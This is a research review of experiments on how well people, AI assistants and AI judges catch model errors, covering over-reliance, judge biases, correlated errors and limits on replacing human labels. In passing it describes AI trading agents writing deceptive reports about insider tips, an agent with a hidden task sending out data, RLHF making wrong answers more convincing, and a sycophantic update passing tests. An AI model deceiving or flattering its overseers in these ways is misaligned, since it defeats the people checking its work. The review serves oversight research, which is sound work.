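The repaired experiment does not answer Wen and colleagues' main question, because it measured accuracy without asking people to judge the answers. A model that is right 72% of the time is still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers could be more convincing than before. If people approved 70.2% of those wrong answers, as in the original study, they would wrongly approve about 20% of all answers, compared with about 22% before the original training and 35% after it. Users would be slightly better off overall, even though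 wrong answers had become harder to catch.

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, make a similar complaint about research on deception and sycophancy in general. They argue that fragile datasets and too few tests of cause and effect lead researchers to read too much into a model's behaviour. In this case, the missing test is a human study like Wen and colleagues', which took only 150 hours. Repeating it with the repaired models would show whether their remaining errors fool more people.

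## Experiments on how often people catch model errors

In Wen and colleagues' hurried reading test, people approved more than 40% of the model's wrong answers even before the model was trained with RLHF. People can do far better in easier conditions, but expertise alone doesn't guarantee that they will. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of solutions in which experts have marked the errors, programmers recognized 98% of the faulty programs, but a clinician recognized only 44% of the flawed medical answers.

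### People and a model on the same questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe the largest experiment of this kind in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, using 416 raters recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some questions ask whether an AI system's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an order, or which of two replies a user preferred. Others test facts or logic. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that group's answer.

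The researchers wanted to know whether people and models make different mistakes. If they do, a combination of the two could beat either one, which is called human-AI complementarity. The researchers measured the "opportunity", which is the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong, and the "risk", which is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right. For people without help and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures and the two overall scores.

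| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Using the person's answer on every question would correct the model on 12.7% of questions but replace a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, a net loss of 2.8 points.

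People correctly answered 36.7% of the questions the model missed, compared with 62.5% of the whole set. The two scores would be the same if people's mistakes had nothing to do with the model's, but many questions that are hard for a model are also hard for people.

Even so, people were a better check on Sonnet than a second model was. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate than the raters overall, but its errors overlapped more with Sonnet's. On the questions Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and the raters'. The errors of Kohli's nine AI judges also overlapped, so their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

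The raters were especially good at recognizing household dangers. In one group of unsafe robot tasks, they refused 48 that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused two that they would have allowed. In a set of reports by AI trading agents that had received insider tips, the raters also correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive. But Sonnet caught every deceptive report that the raters caught, plus four that they missed.

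These percentages are not error rates for ordinary AI use. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people have little to correct when a model is nearly always right. They also treated each group of three raters as one person. On the cultural knowledge questions, these groups were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 60.2% for individual raters.

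### Why a program can't easily choose whom to trust

Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so a developer combining human and model answers needs a rule for choosing between them. Most rules use confidence. For example, a rule might select the model's answer unless the model's confidence is low, or select whichever answer has higher confidence.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, statistical adjustment and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported the rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's that did best on the test questions, which a developer could know only in hindsight. Even so, the results were on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. Some combinations helped a little. With Sonnet and unassisted people, taking the more confident answer raised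 accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%, but picking the correct answer whenever either source had it would have reached 79.1%.

Stated confidence is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. If one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the three raters is a weaker guide, at 64%.

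The most dangerous errors are also hard to find this way, because a model can be consistently wrong. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, people had the right answer, but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The rule treated this as a tie in confidence and kept the model's answer. Two other rules ignored confidence and instead used a language model to read the question and decide who should answer it. On the robot and deception questions, all three rules missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections.

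An earlier experiment by an overlapping team suggested that such rules may improve accuracy only slightly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%, and people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. On questions about deception, the model's confidence did not help predict whether it was right.

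### Seeing the model's answer first

If a program can't pick out the model's errors, people might still find more of them with AI help. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, so they couldn't tell which one it had rated highest. In the second, Gemini broke the question into smaller steps, filled in those it was confident about and left the others to the rater.

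| Kind of help | People's accuracy where the model was wrong | Where the model was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it | 7.3 points higher with help | 62.5% without, 61.7% with |
| Question in steps (Gemini) | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it | 11.5 points higher with help | 62.5% without, 64.5% with |

People scored much lower with either kind of help on the questions the model gets wrong, although the steps look useful when judged by overall accuracy. Those questions are the main ones for which a developer who already has the model's answer needs people. With the three suggestions, the opportunity shrinks from 12.7% to about 7.1% of all questions, and a perfect chooser could reach only about 72% accuracy.

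This pattern, in which people accept an AI answer they would have rejected or never thought of by themselves, is called over-reliance. In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. All three unassisted raters correctly judged that the report was not deceptive. The three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

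Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top suggestion on a deception question was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose one of the suggestions chose the right one. The steps also left little room for independent thought. Gemini had already filled in 96% of them on the cultural questions, so most raters were reviewing its steps instead of adding their own.

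Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. They collected the three sets of answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that participants were randomly assigned to them. They also tested each kind of help with only one model. On two datasets, the comparison models could search the web but the assistants could not, so raters sometimes saw worse answers than the model's official ones. On one of these datasets, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the three suggestions.

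Small differences in method can also reverse such a result. On the same factual questions, the unassisted group at first had about seven votes per question, while the assisted groups had about three. Combining more votes gives a more accurate answer, so AI help looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra votes.

Xu and colleagues found a milder effect. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, but only on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. They call this over-reliance because the help did so little where people most needed it. But accuracy on the model's errors did not fall, as people had done badly on these questions without help and so had fewer correct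 answers to change to wrong ones.

Some raters also settled on the first suggestion and ignored the second, even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues randomized the order of the suggestions, which prevents one model from always benefiting from this habit, but raters can still overlook a correct second suggestion.

It may be better to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which raters who saw search results and evidence in this way were better at judging when to rely on the AI. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They tested neither idea, and nobody knows yet whether either would work on the deception questions, where there may be no outside source to check.

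### Expertise and time

The people in both experiments were mostly not experts. Whether experts do much better depends on the task, as the medical part of *FindTheFlaws* shows. Recchia and colleagues gave clinicians difficult exam questions with long answers by GPT-4, choosing the questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on about 80% of them. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

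To measure how well one expert does alone, the researchers gave a single clinician half an hour and compared the clinician's judgments with the reference answers. The clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but flagged only 44% of the flawed ones, and named the same error as the reference expert in 34% of those tested. Some of the misses may be honest disagreements, since most of the clinicians had trained in Britain and the exam was American. The 34% figure also depends on an AI model, which decided whether two descriptions of an error matched.

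Knowing how often the model fails may help some experts. Partway through the experiment, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the answer key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The others, who divided the same questions among themselves, hardly changed.

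Experts did much better on a narrower task, in which three clinicians marked each sentence of an argument about surgery. Their majority vote flagged 90% of the flawed sentences. The comparison with the exam questions isn't fair, because the researchers had dropped every sentence on which their two original reviewers disagreed, and only 39 flawed sentences remained. But checking one sentence at a time makes it harder to accept a long answer just because most of it sounds right.

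In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in Python code. They compared it with contractors from the group that labeled ChatGPT's training data, who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT.

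McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors missed bugs, in order of importance: they made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. More time would probably not have made up for not knowing the library. In Shi and colleagues' data, too, people often took much longer with AI help without becoming more accurate.

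Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer invented ones. So by 2024, people were already adding more by rejecting a model's false alarms than by finding bugs it had missed. Current models are far better at code than CriticGPT, so people probably find an even smaller share of the bugs now.

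### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can also notice an error and then do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. After scoring each video on their own, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points. They told the participants that the AI judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

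The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where a catch meant rating their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught bigger errors more often, with a rate of 29% when the score was off by two points, 41% for three and 55% for four, which is the gap between the worst and best possible scores.

A false-alarm rate of 10% matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI scores are badly wrong. At these rates, reviewers would catch 22 of them and also object to 95 of the 950 good scores. About four in five objections would be mistaken, and the people following them up might soon stop taking them seriously.

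Experts who objected to an AI score rarely changed their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Keeping their ratings protected them from copying bad scores, but a developer who looked only at the revised scores would miss most of the errors the experts had noticed. A form with a separate question about whether the AI is wrong would capture many more of them.

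When the AI had not been tampered with, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its comments. Dong and colleagues had no group that scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may come from practice. One researcher also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which favours the AI. The improvement was smaller when the researchers used only the experts' first scores as the reference.

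In one video about cell division, the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge flagged it. One expert had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. The experts knew how to teach but not necessarily biology, so having more of them didn't help catch the error.

### Long records and claims that can be checked

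An AI agent that works in a web browser can produce pages of notes and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use one such agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI. When asked to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. They found the agent's log long and repetitive, and it was sometimes wrong. On another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

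The researchers then designed a display that sets out what the task requires and what the agent has assumed, and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers don't consider meaningful, though a test with 12 people could easily miss a moderate gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Users would probably still give the display good reviews.

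People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a date or never open a page. In an earlier comparison of three designs, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart, which emphasized the process most. Yet they felt lost when a display left out the process altogether.

People's reports of their own checking are hard to rely on. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check AI output, for example against other sources online, but the survey can't show how many mistakes they find.

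Breaking long material into smaller questions helps if they are the right questions. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini do this, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories. People contributed little to this gain, because the model passed them only 0.5% of the smaller questions. Accuracy didn't improve on the deception questions. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

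Legal review is the clearest success so far. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an assistant that recommends a decision on each requirement and links it to highlighted quotes from the case file, which averages about 55 pages. The software looks up each quote in the original papers and discards any it can't find. In a randomized trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster.

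Averaged over the seven requirements, students without help were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. The assistant therefore cut the students' errors by nearly half, but most of the gain came from its own accuracy. Worledge and colleagues found that assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that unassisted students had avoided. The time limit may have helped the assisted group slightly, because the website marked any requirement left unfinished after 10 minutes as satisfied.

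These students saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, as Shi and colleagues' raters did, and it mostly helped them. Two differences probably matter. The assistant was right far more often than the models in the other experiment, so following it led to fewer mistakes. Students could also click on a quote and see within seconds whether the date of the last payment was really there, while a rater reading an AI's argument that a message is deceptive has nothing comparable to look up. The assistant reduced errors and time most on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, where confirming an answer is much quicker than finding one.

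Having a definite test for errors also explains much of the programmers' 98%. Recchia and colleagues gave them short programs for competition problems, with an exact statement of what each program had to do. Anyone who called a program wrong had to supply an input on which it failed. OpenAI's contractors worked with less precise requests from real users and had no such test.

The same programmers did badly at judging arguments. When an explanation reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, they named the reference error only 26% of the time. This is partly because people disagree about which flaw to name, but reviewers also seem to check less carefully once they know that the conclusion is right. This is a problem for anyone who trains models on their reasoning as well as their answers, because labelers may reward a bad argument that reaches the right answer.

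A checklist and enough time can help people catch errors even without AI. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 real requests for default judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused them. The court's lawyers have about four minutes per case. The students without AI had up to 10 minutes and an explicit list of requirements, and rejected 73% of the cases with serious defects, though there were only 11 of these. The trial can't separate the effect of the list from that of the extra time.

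### Faults that nobody planted

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know where the errors are. They can plant errors or collect ones that someone has already found, but each method leaves out a different part of the problem.

McAleese and colleagues used both planted and natural bugs. To plant bugs, contractors edited working code and checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. These bugs were subtle and severe, but no model had made them. The natural bugs were errors that labelers had reported during ordinary work, which are easier for people because a person has already caught each one. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. Neither figure covers natural bugs that every labeler missed, which are the ones that end up in training data.

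Omissions are particularly easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. He didn't test people, who may or may not share this weakness. If an answer says ibuprofen is safe for back pain but doesn't mention blood pressure, a labeler has no false sentence to object to.

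Reference answers can also be wrong. While looking for examples of over-reliance, Shi and colleagues found a record of an AI agent's work that raters with AI help had called suspicious, contradicting the reference answer. The agent had in fact sent out data as the model described, so the raters had been marked wrong for a sound judgment. The reference answer seemed to record whether the agent's hidden task had succeeded rather than whether the agent had behaved suspiciously. In the cell-division video, the AI judge was right but would have been marked wrong if the reference answer had come from the 12 experts alone.

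The biggest gap in these experiments is that every rater knew what to look for, because the form asked whether a message was deceptive, a program was faulty or a payment date was correct. A labeler who is excellent at catching planted factual errors could still mark a warm, flattering and accurate reply as good, much as OpenAI's sycophantic update passed its tests in 2025. Reviewers who are asked to report anything odd, without a list of faults, can catch such problems, but researchers can't score their work in the same way because they don't know how many problems there were to find.

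## Whether AI judges can replace human ones

Expert judgment of professional work is slow and expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. That is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or a year of full-time work for one person.

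An AI judge costs far less than a human one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges and reported April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. Even a 100,000-token comparison would cost at most 50 cents to read. A developer can also run the same judge on every new model. This is hard with people, according to *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts graded AI answers to executive decision tasks. The original experts may not be available when the next model comes out, and a different panel would give different scores.

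Older automatic methods can't grade open-ended answers well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that fixed rules for grading such answers are very hard to write, and that counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer doesn't work either. It proposes asking a language model to pick the better of two answers or to score a single answer. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers quickly adopted this method.

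### What an agreement rate can hide

For GDPval, OpenAI trained a judge based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap matters more than its size suggests. The measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a judge that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The experts scored at most 21 points more than such a judge would, and the AI judge at most 16.

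The AI judge also did worse when it assessed work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably. The judge had no internet access, could run only Python code and handled sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI released it as a cheaper option but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

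Norman and colleagues report agreement in two ways. One is the share of comparisons in which the judge and the human label match. The other is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judge and the labels match, and p_e is how often they would match if the verdicts were unrelated to the labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labeled by human experts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. All 21 judges showed a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa.

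Chance agreement alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. If people chose each of two answers equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The matching rate leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but the kappa figure probably includes them, so part of the gap may come from AI judges picking a winner in those comparisons.

A judge can also score well on MT-Bench without being good at recognising correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, matched the experts 84.1% of the time, less than a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Llama scored 66% and Gemini 96%. MT-Bench mostly tests whether a judge can predict which answer people like, and a weak model can do that nearly as well as a strong one. Gemini's JudgeBench score is also good evidence that the best AI judges can be very accurate when a question has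 a definite answer.

Fine-grained scores can be misleading too. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes a test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that its grades distinguished only three levels of quality, so the gap between a 7 and a 9 did not reflect a difference in quality.

### Position, length and style

AI judges can be more consistent than people but repeat the same errors. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, favoured one position by about 69% to 31%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 63% to 37%. Both gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95, so a developer who checked only for repeatability would have rated them highly. Among the more capable models, Claude Opus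 4.6 had almost no position bias, but GPT-5.4 favoured one position by about 58% to 42%. Developers can reduce the problem by running every comparison in both orders.

Early AI judges often preferred longer answers, but among these 21 judges the correlation between an answer's length and the verdict was never above 0.011. Norman and colleagues used only one set of grading instructions, so the bias might reappear with other instructions.

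Correcting for length can make an AI judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the correction helped when the extra words were padding. But in a set of news summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and after the correction the judge identified only 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. Finding out whether length is a sign of quality in a particular task usually requires collecting human labels before applying the correction.

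Simple remedies can reduce other biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that warning a judge about likely biases, or having it recheck its verdict, reduced the influence of confident wording, claims of authority and formatting. These tests used factual questions with clear answers, so they don't show whether the remedies work for advice or creative writing.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

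If an AI judge has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with every blood-pressure tablet, it will mark answers that repeat the mistake as correct and answers that give the proper warning as wrong. A second judge from another company helps only if it has not learned the same mistake.

Different models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

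To see how this affects grading, Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, marking the others against its answers. Weaker models scored higher than they deserved, especially if they came from the judge's own company, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked correct. Stronger models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

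*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in judges that read written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the judge had rated the less accurate model higher.

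Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges on 39 models and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 after they accounted for each model's accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking therefore isn't enough to make the ranking fair. The judges were open models much weaker than current ones, and the effect was larger for the smaller models. But the study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

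Using a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, at grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be the judges' errors, since the human raters also disagreed on some items.

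Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, which was worth only about two independent votes, fits the same pattern.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer can correct for a judge's bias by having people label a small sample of answers to measure it, then subtracting it from the judge's score on a much larger set. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that this can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

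They assume that each answer is either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that people label a random sample. The corrected score must be right on average. They also assume that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. This is a common situation when a developer uses an existing model to judge a new and better one.

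Take a model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge that agrees with the human labels on 890 of its answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The judge alone would give the model a score of 83%, seven points too low. Human labels can reveal this bias, but the developer needs enough of them to measure it precisely. Dorner and colleagues prove that even unlimited free verdicts from the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

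1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In this example ρ² is 0.31, so the factor is 1.45. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs about 690.

Under these assumptions ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the factor cannot exceed 2, even with 89% agreement. Agreement can be high without saving any labels. In this example, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the human labels 90% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were wrong.

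Uncorrected verdicts can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 more. The judge accepts the wrong answers it shares with each model, 15 for A and five for B, so it scores A at 95 and B at 85, although B is better. If a developer knows only a judge's agreement rate, an 85% rate guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

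Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on real test results. The factor stayed below 2 almost everywhere, and often well below it. It exceeded 2 when a leading model judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but not enough to exceed the limit for the best models.

The limit is less strict if the judge is better at judging than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of the labels by up to 4. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce, and a developer may be able to train a specialised judge for others. The theorem also applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts. If they are less accurate than the model, their labels can't replace more than half of the experts' labels either.

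### When the better answer loses

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether an AI judge can recognise a correction that a model made only because someone complained. The experiment had four steps:

1. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics. A model spoiled each answer in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. One spoiled database command deleted every user account when it should have deleted only the inactive ones.
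2. The same model wrote a short complaint, in the style of a casual user, explaining how to fix the fault.
3. Another model revised each spoiled answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash was the stronger reviser and Qwen3-8B the weaker one.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which knew about the complaint, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. In a separate test it saw only the conversation and the two revisions, and chose the better one.

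The complaints helped both models fix faults. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the faults with the complaints and 86.3% without them, while Qwen3-8B fixed 80.8% with them and 49.2% without. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint had fixed the fault and the revision made without it had not. They repeated the test with complaints from real conversations, keeping those that an AI model classified as applying to any user with the same question.

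| Cases where only the complaint led to a fix | Number | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the faulty answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, stronger reviser | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Constructed, weaker reviser | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real, stronger reviser | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, weaker reviser | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

When the judge compared a spoiled answer directly with the original, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. This comparison was easier because the two answers were almost identical apart from the fault, whereas two revisions can differ in many ways. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes to tone, formatting and length, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge often rewarded polish over substance. For example, it may prefer a revision about ibuprofen that has neat headings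 and the wrong advice to one that is plainer but correct.

The results for real complaints are much less certain. When people checked samples of the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the fault, kappa was 0.81 for the constructed cases but only 0.24 for the real ones, so many of the real cases may not belong in the table. Real users can also be mistaken. If a user wrongly insists that ibuprofen is safe with her tablets, a revision that gives in to her counts as a fix, and a judge that prefers the other revision counts as wrong.

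Even the 54.6% may be too low. People who checked 64 of the spoiled answers found three that were borderline or not really spoiled. At that rate, about 94 of the 2,000 spoiled answers would have no clear fault. These would tend to be among the 205 selected cases, because a reviser without the complaint would see nothing to fix.

No one knows whether people would have chosen better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revisions to check the judge, but gave up because the answers were so long and covered so many specialised subjects. In the constructed cases, the complaint came from a model that had exact information about the fault. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing about a fault. Real users sometimes know about one because they tried the answer and it failed, but the experiment doesn't show that a human judge reading the same two answers would notice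 the fault.

### Blind spots in revising and judging

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model is worse at judging revisions to answers it would revise badly itself. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of revisions that Qwen3-8B had made to flawed answers. Qwen had seen a complaint about the answer when making one revision in each pair, and only that revision fixed the flaw. Gemini chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the original answer without the complaint, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the complaint to do so.

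This also helps explain why the main judge did so much better with the weaker reviser. Gemini 3.1 Pro could often easily handle faults that Qwen3-8B could not, but it had difficulty with those that Gemini 3 Flash could not handle. Qwen3-8B was 67.6% accurate when judging its own revisions, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same cases.

Some faults are harder than others for both people and models, so the 15-point drop doesn't prove that models are especially bad at judging their own kind of mistake. Whatever the cause, a judge about as capable as the tested model will miss more of the faults that the model can't correct alone, which are the ones where the developer most needs outside help.

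### Dividing the work

AI judges are well suited to frequent tests during development, when a developer wants to notice large changes quickly and can accept some error. They are also useful for grading models much weaker than themselves and for questions with definite answers. Tools can make them useful for more tasks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict, and Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, found that running code or searching the web often, but not always, improved AI judgments.

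People should still label a random sample for each new model, because an AI judge's bias can change from one model to the next. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) studies how few labels are enough to measure a judge's performance. The labels have to come from people who can judge the task, since groups of non-experts were less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an experiment by Shi and colleagues. Experts' time is best spent on close comparisons between leading models, work whose quality is hard to define, and following up users' complaints.

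Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that laboratories still use human A/B tests for qualities that benchmarks can't measure. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week in February 2026, their main benchmark scores were almost equal, and the differences that mattered became clear only when people used them.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses only people to grade AI work on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's work with that of the professional who did the original job, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an AI's design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. They also judged that AI systems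 could not yet do the grading, which involves opening many kinds of files and examining drawings, video and 3D models. AI judges have improved since that assessment in October 2025.

The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because the best AI agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. With far more work near the borderline, the agreement rate is now a better measure of how reliable the evaluators' judgments are, and it may well be lower.

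## Red-teaming contests and comparisons of human and automated attackers

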